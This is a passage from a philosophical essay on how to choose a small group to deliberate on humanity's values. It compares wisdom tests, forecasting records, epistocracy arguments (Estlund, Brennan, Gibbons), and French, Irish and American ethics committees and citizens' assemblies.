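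Susan Wolf's objection in *Moral Saints* (1982) applies even if everyone can recognise a saint. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and argues that this is not an attractive ideal for a human life. A person who spends every hour helping others has no time to read novels, learn the oboe or improve a backhand. Saints may also have to avoid cynical or sarcastic wit, which requires looking for the worst in people. It makes little difference whether they act out of love or duty, because either way morality crowds out the other things that make a life rich.

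Wolf's argument matters for choosing a panel, though that was not her subject. What humanity should value surely includes music, sport, jokes and curiosity as well as the relief of suffering. People who have given up most of these things for the sake of others may be poor judges of their value. This objection has less force against actual exemplars than against Wolf's perfect saint, since someone can feed the poor for decades and still love music, and organisers could check for this. Still, it suggests that a panel with a hundred exemplars might also need other kinds of people.

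### Interviews that score wisdom

Psychologists have also tried to measure wisdom directly. Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin asked people to think aloud about difficult problems in other people's lives. In one, a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the participant has to say what one should consider and do. Trained raters then score the transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria, which Baltes and Staudinger (2000) explain in *Wisdom*:

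- knowledge of human life
- knowledge of how to handle its problems
- awareness of how age, history and circumstances affect a case
- tolerance of different values
- recognition of uncertainty and skill in dealing with it.

A respondent who says only that fifteen is too young scores low. A high-scoring respondent might add that the girl could be terminally ill, or live in a country where people marry early.

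Clinical psychologists did well in these interviews, which raised the suspicion that the test favoured psychologists because psychologists had written it. *People Nominated as Wise* (Baltes and colleagues, 1995) therefore also tested well-known people whom Berlin journalists had nominated as wise. The nominees did at least as well as the clinical psychologists. This is good evidence that interview scores and public reputation reflect some shared quality, though that quality could be a thoughtful, worldly way of talking rather than wisdom.

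The fourth criterion is the most troublesome for moral deliberation. Although Baltes and Staudinger did not mean that all values are equally good, someone in 1800 who said that slavery was wrong regardless of local custom might have scored lower than a man who explained both sides with sympathy. Whether that man was wiser is a moral question, and raters who follow the scoring manual have already partly answered it.

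The psychologist Igor Grossmann uses a similar method but pays more attention to how people reason about conflicts. His raters look for intellectual humility, attention to other people's perspectives, awareness that a situation may change, and a search for compromise. Grossmann and colleagues (2013) found in *A Route to Well-Being* that people who reasoned this way tended to be more satisfied with their lives and to have better relationships, whereas intelligence was not linked to well-being. But a person can have a satisfying life and good relationships and still be wrong about moral questions, such as the moral status of animals.

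Organisers would also want to know whether someone who scores well on one problem will later score well on another. Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise Reasoning in the Face of Everyday Life Challenges*, asked people to keep a diary of daily difficulties and how they had thought about them. Some people reasoned more wisely than others on average, but the same person also varied a great deal from day to day. Grossmann and Kross (2014) had already found one reason for such variation in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*. Their participants reasoned more wisely about the infidelity of a friend's partner than about that of their own. The difference disappeared when they considered their own problem from an outsider's point of view.

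A single interview is therefore a weak basis for choosing someone who will deliberate for centuries. If changing viewpoint improves reasoning this easily, organisers could build it into any group's procedures, including those of a group drawn by lot.

### What ordinary raters reward

Organisers who distrust psychologists' criteria could let the public score candidates' moral advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, answer readers' dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had already answered in "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

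The model's advice may have been better, but the ratings can't show this, because people may rate advice highly simply for being enjoyable to read. Developers train such models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the model had in effect been trained for this kind of test, while Appiah had to write an interesting column. If organisers chose deliberators by public rating, they should expect candidates to learn what raters enjoy.

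The ratings are more useful on the authorship reading, where it helps to know whose reasoning people find convincing. But a quick reaction to a few paragraphs is quite different from permanently accepting a set of values.

### Why forecasters have scores

Unlike all these methods, forecasting can be checked against what happens. In the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, thousands of volunteers entered a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They estimated the probability of world events, such as a country holding an election by a certain date. The organisers scored every estimate once the outcome was known.

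The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If such events happen 80 per cent of the time, this forecaster will average 0.16, while someone who always says 50 per cent will average 0.25. Forecasters do best in the long run by stating the probability they believe, because exaggerated confidence worsens their score more when they are wrong than it improves it when they are right.

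After each year, the project named the top 2 per cent or so of its forecasters "superforecasters". Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that about 70 per cent of them kept the title the following year. Very few would have kept it by luck alone, so the scores must have measured a lasting ability.

Three features of the tournament made this possible. Someone neutral could say what had happened, the answers arrived within months, and each forecaster answered many questions. Ethics fails on the first, since no event shows whether it is wrong to farm pigs. Organisers could replace that question with one that has an outcome, such as whether most Germans in 2050 will think it wrong, but then they would be scoring predictions of opinion. Someone who correctly predicted that a society would come to accept torture would earn an excellent score without showing any moral insight. (On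 the authorship reading, an ability to predict what people will accept after reflection might be worth having.)

A good record on only a few questions may also be luck. If 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one will get all ten right. Someone known for good moral judgement usually has a record of a few major stands, perhaps against slavery and for votes for women, and these often come from a single outlook, so they hardly count as separate tests. With billions of people to choose from, organisers would find a great many impressive records that were partly luck.

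Superforecasters could still help the group to judge consequences, but two of them with identical scores can want opposite futures.

### Whether the knowledgeable reason worse

A simpler filter would be to require candidates to know some history, science and economics. Organisers might do this on the assumption that informed people reason better. Critics of epistocracy dispute that assumption, and *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons, 2022) sets out their objection and replies to it.

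The charge starts from evidence that people who know more about politics also tend to be more partisan. Their political beliefs are often part of how they see themselves, so they have more to defend. In experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, the better-informed participants more often looked for arguments on their own side and spent more effort attacking opposing arguments. Their opinions also moved further apart. If this is typical, a knowledge test would select people who are very good at defending what they already think.

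Gibbons replies that the experimenters set a low standard for being knowledgeable. Taber and Lodge used 17 questions, such as what proportion of Congress can override a president's veto, and counted the top half of their sample as sophisticated. An Italian study used three questions. Such tests provide little information about people with a deep knowledge of economics or political science, and there is some evidence that the best informed resist partisan influence better than the moderately informed. Gibbons concedes that nobody has shown that real experts reason more fairly.

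He also argues that motivation, rather than knowledge, causes the bias. People who care strongly about politics learn more about it and also defend their side harder. Those who know little are often uninterested rather than fair-minded, and Taber and Lodge found that their opinions were about as extreme as everyone else's. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ignorance is a virtue, but organisers who use a knowledge test may still select committed partisans, as Gibbons recognises. People who have devoted their lives to moral questions are likely to be among the most committed.

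Gibbons's solution is to test for fair-mindedness as well as knowledge. Examiners could check whether candidates change their minds when the evidence goes against them, and whether they can state the strongest case for a view they oppose. General tests of rationality would be cheaper, but he notes the legal scholar Dan Kahan's suggestion that people who do well on them may be more biased about politics. Thorough testing would cost too much for a whole electorate, so Gibbons recommends it for small bodies, such as a council of experts that can veto laws.

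A hundred deliberators would be a small body of this kind. But the cost depends on how many candidates the examiners test, and with billions of possible candidates, someone would have to draw up a shortlist first. Fair-mindedness is also a good goal but an incomplete one, since Gibbons points out that an open mind is no advantage when the new evidence is misleading. His best evidence that giving experts more power works comes from institutions such as independent central banks. He takes it from the economist Garett Jones, who recommends delegation where a debate is "less about values and more about facts", whereas the deliberators' task would be mostly about values.

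### Illustrative arithmetic for a biased certifier

Suppose organisers find a test that correlates somewhat with wisdom but also favours people who share the certifier's outlook. This can happen without the certifier intending it, because raters may find familiar opinions more thoughtful. The correlations in the following arithmetic are invented for illustration.

Scores on the test follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the organisers take the top 1 in 1,000. The people they choose will average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out scores are.) To find how far this moves the group on some other quality, multiply 3.37 by the correlation between the test and that quality:

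- If the test correlates 0.2 with wisdom, the group gains 0.2 × 3.37 = 0.67 standard deviations in wisdom.
- If it correlates 0.4 with sharing the certifier's outlook, the group shifts 0.4 × 3.37 = 1.35 standard deviations towards that outlook.

In a group chosen by lottery, about 50 of every hundred members would be above the population's midpoint in wisdom. If wisdom and outlook also follow bell curves, the test raises this to about 75. But it puts about 93 on the certifier's side of the midpoint in outlook, compared with about 50 under a lottery.

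A stricter cut-off would increase both the gain in wisdom and the shift in outlook, but the shift would still be twice the gain. If the organisers took the top 1 in 10 instead, the gain would be 0.35 and the shift 0.70. Only a test with a higher correlation with wisdom relative to its correlation with outlook would improve this ratio.

How much the shift matters depends on what the deliberators are meant to do. On the discovery reading, the shift does no harm if the certifier's outlook happens to be right, but could ruin the result if that outlook is wrong. On the authorship reading, the shift replaces much of humanity's range of values with those of one person or institution, however much wiser the deliberators are. The organisers could estimate the 0.4 by giving the certifier and the candidates the same questionnaire about their values, but they have no comparable way to estimate the 0.2.

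## Citizens' assemblies and ethics committees at work on moral questions

Governments already choose members of ethics committees for their competence and members of citizens' assemblies by lot. The two usually work on different questions in different countries, but in France both reported on assisted dying within a year of each other, and Parliament later legislated on it.

### The French ethics committee

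France's National Consultative Ethics Committee, the CCNE, has about 45 members besides its president. Most are researchers, or people whom public institutions select for their competence and interest in ethics. The President of the Republic picks five others from the country's main philosophical and religious traditions, and also names the committee's president. Jean-François Delfraissy, the committee's president in 2022, said at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, that François Hollande had appointed him and Emmanuel Macron had renewed his term.

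The committee chose the subject itself in June 2021. According to CCNE's *Questions éthiques relatives aux situations de fin de vie* (2022), a working group held 38 hearings, many of them with doctors. Members discussed the text at ten meetings and voted on it at the last one, on 30 June 2022. French law already let doctors sedate incurable patients until death, but only when death was very near. The committee asked about people whose suffering is just as hard to treat but who have weeks or months to live.

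Its members started from two principles, solidarity with the most vulnerable and respect for autonomy. They held that a right to life does not create a duty to live, so one may weigh that right against a person's freedom to decide about their own life. They acknowledged that anyone who regards the right to life as supreme will refuse to weigh it. The majority concluded that assisted suicide for these patients could be ethical under strict conditions, provided the state also improved palliative care. Members disagreed about patients too disabled to take a lethal drug themselves. Some thought refusing them a doctor's help would be discrimination, while others would accept no exception to the ban on killing. The committee left that question to Parliament.

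Eight members signed a dissent. They agreed with the majority that people die badly in France, but they would not discuss a new law until everyone had access to palliative care, because some patients might otherwise choose death because they could not get treatment. They also feared that sick, disabled and old people would see such a law as a sign that some lives are not worth living. Two of the eight had belonged to the working group that held the hearings, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

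Nine years earlier, the same committee had taken the opposite position. AP-HP's *Avis n°121 du CCNE du 1er juillet 2013* (2013), a summary by the Paris public hospitals, notes that members strongly reaffirmed the ban on causing another person's death. Eight members signed a separate text that time too, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, but in 2013 those eight were open to changing the law. The palliative care specialist Régis Aubry presented the 2013 opinion and helped write the 2022 one. Most of the other seats changed hands between the two opinions, some only ten weeks before the 2022 vote. An outsider cannot tell whether the position changed because members were persuaded by the arguments or because new members were appointed.

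### The French citizens' convention

The committee had asked for a national debate before any new law and had suggested including a citizens' convention. Macron announced a citizens' consultation on the day the committee's opinion came out, with the opinion as its starting point, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. CESE, an advisory assembly of unions, employers and associations, organised it. Recruiters called random telephone numbers and used quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. AP-HP's *Rapport de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie, Avril 2023* (2023) reports that 184 members worked for 27 days. The Prime Minister had asked them whether the rules on end-of-life care suited the situations people face or needed to change.

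The members voted on the main question in February 2023, with 167 of the 184 present, according to Vie publique's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023). Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that 84 per cent found the existing rules inadequate, and that 75 per cent wanted to allow assisted dying while 19 per cent did not. In the final report, support stood at 76 per cent and opposition at 23.2 per cent, so further discussion had evidently not reduced opposition. Supporters cited freedom of choice and suffering that existing law did not address. Opponents made much the same case as the committee's dissenters, citing the risk to vulnerable people and a palliative care law that the state had never properly applied.

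The members approved the whole report with 92 per cent in favour, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. If the same people took part in both votes, at least 15 per cent of them opposed assisted dying but still endorsed the document that recommended it. That would mean most of the minority accepted the report as a fair account of the debate.

The convention's supporters of assisted dying disagreed about what form it should take. CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) gives the two main positions, which appear below with the committee's answers and the law Parliament eventually passed.

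| Question | Ethics committee, 2022 | Citizens' convention, 2023 | Law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow assisted dying? | Could be ethical under strict conditions; eight members dissented | 76% for, 23.2% against | 291 deputies for, 241 against |
| Who gives the drug? | The patient; no agreement about patients who are unable to | Patient's choice of self or doctor (39.9%); the patient, with a doctor as the exception (28.2%) | The patient, or a doctor or nurse if the patient is physically unable |

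### The law and the two bodies

The Assembly passed the law on 15 July 2026, with 29 abstentions, after the Senate had rejected it three times, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld it on 14 August with three reservations. Under two of them, pharmacists can also refuse to take part, as can whole institutions where patients have a local alternative, according to La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir*. The government published the law five days later.

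France's assisted-dying law was not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026. Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur* quotes the health minister as promising the necessary decrees for January 2027, with the law applying from the same month. Under the draft procedure described in Robillard's *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (2026), the assisted-dying procedure ends if a patient wants palliative care and cannot get it. This answers part of the dissenters' worry, at least on paper. Parliament also passed a separate bill on access to palliative care, which became law in May, before the vote on assisted dying.

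Deputies settled on the form that 28.2 per cent of the convention had wanted, rather than the free choice that 39.9 per cent preferred. Some members of the ethics committee had proposed something close to this form for patients unable to act themselves. The appointed body and the one chosen by lot had therefore reached positions close to each other and to the law, and a minority in each objected for similar reasons.

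The convention's agreement with the committee adds much less support than it would if the convention had reached its verdict independently, as Goldman's argument about copied forecasts implies. The convention began from the committee's opinion, and both consulted the same small circle of French end-of-life specialists. Neither body corrected the other, so the French case cannot show what happens when a body chosen by lot and a selected one disagree. Even if they had disagreed, there would have been no independent standard for judging which was right.

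### Ireland's assembly and its referendum

In Ireland, voters themselves decided the question of abortion after a citizens' assembly had reported on it. From 1983 the Irish constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out nearly all abortions. A polling company recruited ninety-nine citizens to resemble the population. Chaired by a Supreme Court judge, they spent five weekends on the question between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, and listened to recordings of women who had faced the decision.

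In the assembly, 87 per cent voted against keeping the constitutional clause as it stood, and 64 per cent would have allowed abortion without a woman having to give a reason, mostly with a limit of 12 or 22 weeks. Many commentators thought these recommendations too liberal for the country. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to remove the clause. The referendum and the assembly's 64 per cent vote were on different questions, although people often cite the similar figures as proof that the assembly mirrored the nation. Voters were deciding whether Parliament could legislate. The government had announced that it would propose abortion on request up to 12 weeks, but some people may have voted yes only to help rape victims or women whose lives were in danger. The assembly's vote against keeping the clause is arguably just as comparable to the referendum, and it was more than 20 points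 higher.

Other Irish cases are less favourable to assemblies. In an earlier convention, where a third of the members were politicians, 79 per cent supported same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters agreed in 2015. A later assembly, on gender equality, recommended replacing the constitution's language on the family and on women's duties in the home. In March 2024, voters rejected two government amendments on these subjects, with about 68 and 74 per cent voting against. The government had weakened the assembly's wording, so it is unclear how far voters were rejecting the assembly's ideas.

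When a referendum result matches an assembly's conclusion, it suggests that a few dozen people can reach conclusions that millions will adopt. This is valuable evidence on the authorship reading, but hardly evidence on the discovery reading, because an assembly that resembles the electorate probably shares its mistakes.

Juries elsewhere have produced results like the French one. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, convened 30 people from across England to consider assisted dying. Of the 28 who voted at the end, 20 thought the law should change, 7 disagreed and one was undecided. In Jersey in 2021, 78 per cent of a jury of 23 had supported assisted dying. Different organisers chose and briefed the three juries, yet the majorities all fell between 71 and 78 per cent, so the outcome probably does not depend on the luck of one draw. But opinion polls in all three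 places had already shown clear majorities for assisted dying, so the jurors may mostly have kept the opinions they arrived with.

### Agreement on cases, disagreement on principles

Appointed experts sometimes agree more than their theories would suggest. The best-known account concerns the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which the United States Congress created in 1974 after the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Its eleven members included doctors, scientists, lawyers and ethicists of different religions and none. Albert Jonsen was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they recall that the commissioners usually agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable and disagreed only when they explained why.

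For example, a researcher studying children might want a blood sample from a healthy child, who gains nothing from giving it. Commissioners could set a limit by comparing this with the small risks that parents already let children run, and then with a more painful procedure. One commissioner might justify the limit by the child's rights and another by the benefit to future patients, but they did not need to agree on the justification to write the rule. Jonsen and Toulmin conclude that moral certainty is found in particular cases, and that principles come afterwards.

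They were both participants and had a theory to defend. The commission was not always unanimous, and one member, David Louisell, dissented over research on fetuses. It also agreed on three general principles in its Belmont Report, respect for persons, beneficence and justice, though these are broad enough for people with opposed theories to share. Still, the pattern is plausible. It is the reverse of what Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments might suggest, since here people's verdicts on cases were what stayed steady.

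Comparing cases would help the deliberators less than it helped the commission, because it works when people already have confident judgements about similar cases, as most parents do about a blood test. Nobody has such judgements about how many minds should exist, or what a copied person is owed. On these questions the deliberators would have to argue from principles, which the commissioners disagreed about.

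### Who appoints the wise

A later American body shows how much power lies with whoever decides who counts as wise. President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001 and chose as its chair Leon Kass, a doctor and ethicist well known for opposing human cloning. In 2002 the members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children. They split over cloning embryos for medical research, with ten favouring a four-year moratorium and seven favouring allowing it under regulation.

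In February 2004 the White House ended the service of two of the seven, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, and appointed three new members. Critics pointed out that some of the new members had taken conservative positions on embryos or abortion in published work, and many bioethicists signed a letter of protest. Blackburn wrote that the council had distorted the science. Kass denied that politics played any part in the changes and defended the council as unusually diverse. Whatever the motive, without Blackburn and May the 2002 vote would have been ten to five before any new member voted, and nobody would have had to answer their arguments. Barack Obama's administration dissolved the council in 2009 and set up its own commission.

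Every replacement on the council could be defended on grounds of competence. Blackburn later won a Nobel Prize, but those who joined in 2004 had distinguished careers too. When many people are qualified and nobody can rank them, the appointing power may choose by opinion and call it merit, which is the credentials problem in practice. Similar suspicions arose in France over the judges who reviewed the assisted-dying law. In *La légitimité du Conseil constitutionnel à l’épreuve de l’aide à mourir (2/2)*, Benzina (2026) examined the careers and past statements of the Constitutional Council's nine members and found many possible grounds for challenging their impartiality.

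A lottery makes this abuse harder, because removing an awkward member means interfering openly with the draw, but it is still possible. In 2018, after finishing its work on abortion, the Irish assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through acquaintances instead of by the agreed method.

### How well people chosen by lot reason

Political scientists have tried to measure the quality of discussion in such bodies with the Discourse Quality Index. Coders read a transcript and score each speech on criteria such as whether the speaker gives reasons, whether those reasons appeal to the common good, and whether the speaker treats other people's arguments with respect. An assertion without a reason gets the lowest score for justification, and a speech with at least two complete reasons gets the highest.

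Marlène Gerber, André Bächtiger and colleagues applied a version of the index to Europolis, a poll with discussion held shortly before the 2009 European elections. The organisers brought 348 people from all 27 member states of the European Union to Brussels for three days to discuss immigration and climate change. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with interpreters, questioned experts and politicians, and filled in questionnaires before and after. In the discussions the researchers coded, almost 30 per cent of participants both gave a sophisticated justification and listened respectfully. Participants were also more likely to change their opinions where the discussion contained better-justified arguments.

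Parliaments do not obviously do better than thirty per cent. Politicians score well mainly in favourable settings, such as second chambers, meetings behind closed doors and debates on issues that do not divide the parties. The more worrying result from Europolis is that working-class participants were less likely to contribute at a high standard. Educated participants can still do most of the arguing even when a draw selects people in the right proportions.

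A high score also does not show whether a conclusion is right, since a group of eloquent, respectful slave-owners could have scored well. In a study of the Swiss, American, German and British legislatures, Bächtiger and colleagues found that better discussion tended to go with more unanimous decisions, but found no evidence that it led to more help for the worst off.

### Kogelmann's objection

Some people's first reaction to government by lot is that ordinary citizens are not clever enough. Alexander Guerrero, who argues for lottocracy, says defenders of lotteries hear this mostly in private. Kogelmann (2026), in *Sortition and cognitive ability*, makes the argument publicly against the proposal to replace elected legislators with randomly selected citizens. He argues that citizens have lower average cognitive ability than the politicians they would replace, and that this would make government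 worse. He rejects some versions of the argument as implausibly strong and defends one as a reason, though not a decisive one, against legislatures chosen by lot.

The objection holds only if people differ meaningfully in cognitive ability, politicians have more of it than the public, and the difference affects how well a country is governed. There is good evidence for the second claim, at least in Sweden, where Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) compared politicians' scores on the tests given to military conscripts with those of the population. Politicians scored clearly higher on average. They also came from a wide range of social backgrounds, so Swedish elections had selected abler people without drawing only from rich families. The third claim is the hardest to establish, because countries differ in so many ways that it is difficult to isolate the effect of their legislators' intelligence.

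Several defenders of sortition have denied that Kogelmann's objection has much force. One reply, which predates it, is Landemore's (2012) argument for random selection based on cognitive diversity. But Grim and colleagues found that groups of the best performers beat random groups on many smoothed landscapes, which limits this reply.

Another reply is that a group can reason better than its average member. Intelligence tests are scaled so that about 2.3 per cent of people score above 130. A random group of a hundred includes two or three of them on average, and has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. A few able members may be enough if the others can recognise a good argument when they hear it. In ethics the others may not recognise it, and then they will outvote the able members or, worse, follow them because they sound clever.

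Defenders can also say that assemblies overcome their members' ignorance by giving them time, papers and experts. Bagg (2022) objects that educating randomly chosen people well enough to write laws would give facilitators and well-connected elites so many chances to manipulate them that the benefits of the lottery would disappear. Bagg would rather use citizens chosen by lot to guard against corruption, a task that depends more on their independence than on their mastery of policy.

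The gap in ability between deliberators chosen by lot and those chosen for ability would be wider than the gap between the public and elected politicians that worries Kogelmann, because organisers could choose the ablest hundred people out of billions. Greater ability would help deliberators follow a long argument or spot a subtle error. It is less clear that it would help them decide what is worth wanting, and the research on partisanship that Gibbons discusses suggests that able people can be very good at defending what they already believe.

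### Briefings and time

Bagg's worry applies to every assembly described here. Members had to be taught about abortion law or the pharmacology of sedation, and organisers decided which experts they would hear, in what order, and which questions would go on the ballot. In Ireland, members could ask for additional speakers and did change the wording of the ballots, which gave them some protection. Appointed committees choose their own witnesses more freely, but their members arrive with professional loyalties, and at the CCNE most of the witnesses were doctors. Emulated deliberators would also need teachers, whether they were chosen by lot or for their wisdom, and the people who wrote the first year's reading list might influence the result more than the selection method did.

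One inexpensive test of organisers' influence would be to draw two assemblies from the same population and have rival organisers brief them on the same question. If supporters of assisted dying briefed one assembly and opponents the other, the difference between the final votes would roughly measure that influence. The same could be done with two panels of philosophers.

No such test could make up for the difference in time. The French convention's 27 days were long for a citizens' assembly, but a subjective century is about 1,350 times as long. People drawn by lot for a few weekends remain ordinary citizens with jobs and families to go back to, which is a large part of their claim to speak for the rest. After ten years together they would be professionals, with favourite arguments, old alliances and their own jargon, and would perhaps resemble an ethics committee more than the public they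 came from.

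## Philosophical arguments: who may decide for everyone

The French convention and the Irish assembly gave advice, and a parliament or the voters then decided. A group chosen for long-term moral deliberation may have nobody above it. If its conclusions are to guide what humanity does, the organisers must show that these hundred people have a right to decide for everyone else. Showing that they would decide well, or that they are popular, is not enough on its own to establish that right.

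### Knowing better and being in charge

The argument for rule by the wise is at least as old as Plato. Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, reconstructs it in three steps:

1. Some answers to political questions are right and others are wrong.
2. A few people know the right answers significantly better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

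Many democrats reject the first step because they think political answers are a matter of preference, or reject the second because they think everyone knows about the same amount. Estlund thinks both replies are too controversial to base the case on. Someone can believe that people deserve equal regard without believing that they are equally wise. Most of us also think that some people judge political questions worse than others, which implies that some judge them better.

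Estlund (2009) instead rejects the third step, the move from knowledge to power, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy" in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. His reply to a would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so expertise looks like a tempting substitute for consent.

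The credentials problem depends on Cholbi's claim that people who are not moral experts cannot identify one. Estlund's objection requires only the weaker claim that reasonable people can disagree about who is wise. Even if half the public correctly identified the wisest hundred people, the other half would still be ruled by people whose wisdom they could reasonably doubt.

On the discovery reading, the argument applies unchanged to the deliberators. On the authorship reading, its first step fails because there is no right answer to know. A weaker version still holds, since some people may be better than others at working out which values everyone could live with, but that skill does not give them a right to impose those values.

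### Acceptable to all qualified points of view

The objection rests on a general requirement that Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* adapts from Rawls. Political authority must be justifiable to the people under it in terms that no "qualified" point of view rejects. In a reply to critics, Estlund (2009) explains that he prefers "qualified" to Rawls's "reasonable" because it is blander and has fewer misleading associations.

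Some objections cannot defeat an arrangement, such as that it fails to make you king, that it gives too much power to the fairies, or that your own race should rule the others. But a point of view can be mistaken and still be qualified, meaning that its objections count. Estlund's example is someone who denies that the pope has special moral knowledge. Even if the pope does have it, this person is neither crazy nor vicious, and should not have to live under rules justified only by the pope's wisdom.

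Every method of selecting the wise has trouble meeting this requirement. Suppose leading universities nominate a hundred philosophers. A devout farmer who thinks academic ethics is a poor guide to life may be wrong, but his view is surely qualified. If a church instead nominates a hundred saints, many of the philosophers will object.

A lottery avoids these comparisons because the organisers need not claim that anyone is wiser than anyone else, but they still have to claim that the group's decisions will respond to reasons. Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a society could settle its disputes by flipping a coin, which treats everybody equally by giving nobody any influence. People object to this because they expect a decision procedure to respond to reasons. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly conducted trial creates a duty to respect its verdict even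 when the verdict is wrong, but only because trials tend to convict the guilty and free the innocent.

The organisers of a lottery would therefore need to show, in a way that qualified people accept, that a random group does better than chance. This is very hard on the discovery reading, because nobody can check how often such groups reach the moral truth. It is easier on the authorship reading, where a good result is one that people can accept, and referendums like Ireland's give some evidence of whether they can.

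The requirement is weakest on the question of which views count as qualified, since Estlund gives no general account of this. If few enough views qualify, everyone who holds one may agree to be ruled by philosophers. No arrangement passes if a very wide range of views qualifies, and some critics suspect that this is Estlund's real position. Whoever decides which views qualify also does part of a certifier's work, such as judging whether the belief that animals do not matter is qualified or vicious.

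### Biases that come with education

John Stuart Mill wanted everyone to have a vote and the better educated to have several. Estlund treats this proposal as the hardest case for his view, because education is much easier to certify than wisdom. He grants that a well-educated population tends to rule itself more wisely, but it does not follow that a society in which only some people are well educated would be better ruled if those people had extra votes. His "demographic objection" is that the educated may also have more of some feature that damages their judgement, which could cancel the benefit of their education. In his example, the people who seek education happen to be more racist than others, even after receiving it.

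An invented example shows how a bias can cancel the benefit of training. Suppose training raises a person's chance of judging a question correctly by 10 percentage points, and a bias lowers it by 20 points in anyone who has it. If 60 per cent of trained people have the bias, they gain 10 points from training and lose an average of 12 to the bias, for a net loss of 2. If 10 per cent of untrained people have it, they also lose an average of 2 points. The trained group then does no better than the untrained one, even though training helped everyone who received it.

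The political theorists Landa and Pevnick note in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that the objection applies even to rulers who sincerely want what is best for everyone. It is therefore relevant to moral exemplars, whose motives we have the least reason to doubt.

Organisers could balance a selected panel for known features such as sex, religion and region, but not for biases that nobody has noticed yet, and finding such biases is a large part of the purpose of a long reflection. This objection removes the confidence that a panel of educated people would do better, but it gives no reason for confidence in anybody else. A random group has the biases of the general public, which may be worse.

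Jason Brennan, a prominent defender of epistocracy, argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that fairness between groups does not imply equal votes for all, and that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection altogether. Landa and Pevnick mention one of these, "government by simulated oracle". Everybody votes, takes a test of political knowledge and records facts such as age, sex and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population, with its mix of groups unchanged, would have voted if everyone had scored full marks.

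This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of acting on what humanity would want if it knew more. On the authorship reading, it is an attractive alternative to choosing a hundred people at all. On the discovery reading, it would need a test of moral knowledge, which brings back the credentials problem. It can also correct only for biases that correlate with the facts people record.

### Brennan's right to competent decisions

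In his main reply to Estlund, Brennan accepts the point of the expert/boss fallacy, that knowing better does not give anyone power over others. In an article that *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes at length, he agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on him, however good it would be for him. He argues instead from what he calls an anti-authority tenet, which holds that people who are incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics should not exercise power over others. He therefore does not need to show that experts have a special right to rule, only that these people lack one.

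Brennan, like Estlund, supports this with the example of juries. If jurors convict a man of murder after ignoring the evidence, or because they dislike his religion, most people would say that the state may not enforce the verdict and that the defendant has been wronged, even if he is guilty. Brennan thinks that voters also decide matters that can deprive people of their property, liberty or lives, so everyone subject to their decisions has a claim to competent decisions made in good faith. Airline pilots must pass tests for a similar reason. Landa and Pevnick observe that nobody tests water-skiers, because a bad one mostly endangers himself.

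A defender of the lottery has to answer this reply. If a random group decided what humanity should value without understanding the arguments, the people who had to live with the result could complain that they had been wronged, and the fairness of the draw would be a poor answer to that complaint.

But Brennan's principle supports setting a minimum standard more than choosing the best people. It excludes anyone incompetent, but gives the wisest hundred no better claim to decide than anyone else who meets the standard. The organisers could therefore satisfy it with a lottery among everyone who met a standard like Rawls's. The principle also concerns how competent a body is when it decides, so training people after the draw might satisfy it just as well as testing them beforehand.

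Someone still has to set the minimum standard. Brennan suggests an "epistocratic council", which anyone could join by passing a demanding exam and which could veto laws. To keep the exam from being rigged, all citizens would vote on which competences it should cover. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, considers this proposal the most serious competitor to ordinary democracy and doubts that Estlund's requirement clearly rules it out. People who cannot agree on who the good judges are may still agree on what qualities a good judge has.

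Vandamme's own objection is about impartiality. A good decision uses suitable means to its end and does not arbitrarily favour some people's basic interests. An exam might improve the choice of means, but it does little for impartiality, because the council's members would be morally imperfect and would not have to answer to the people they might neglect.

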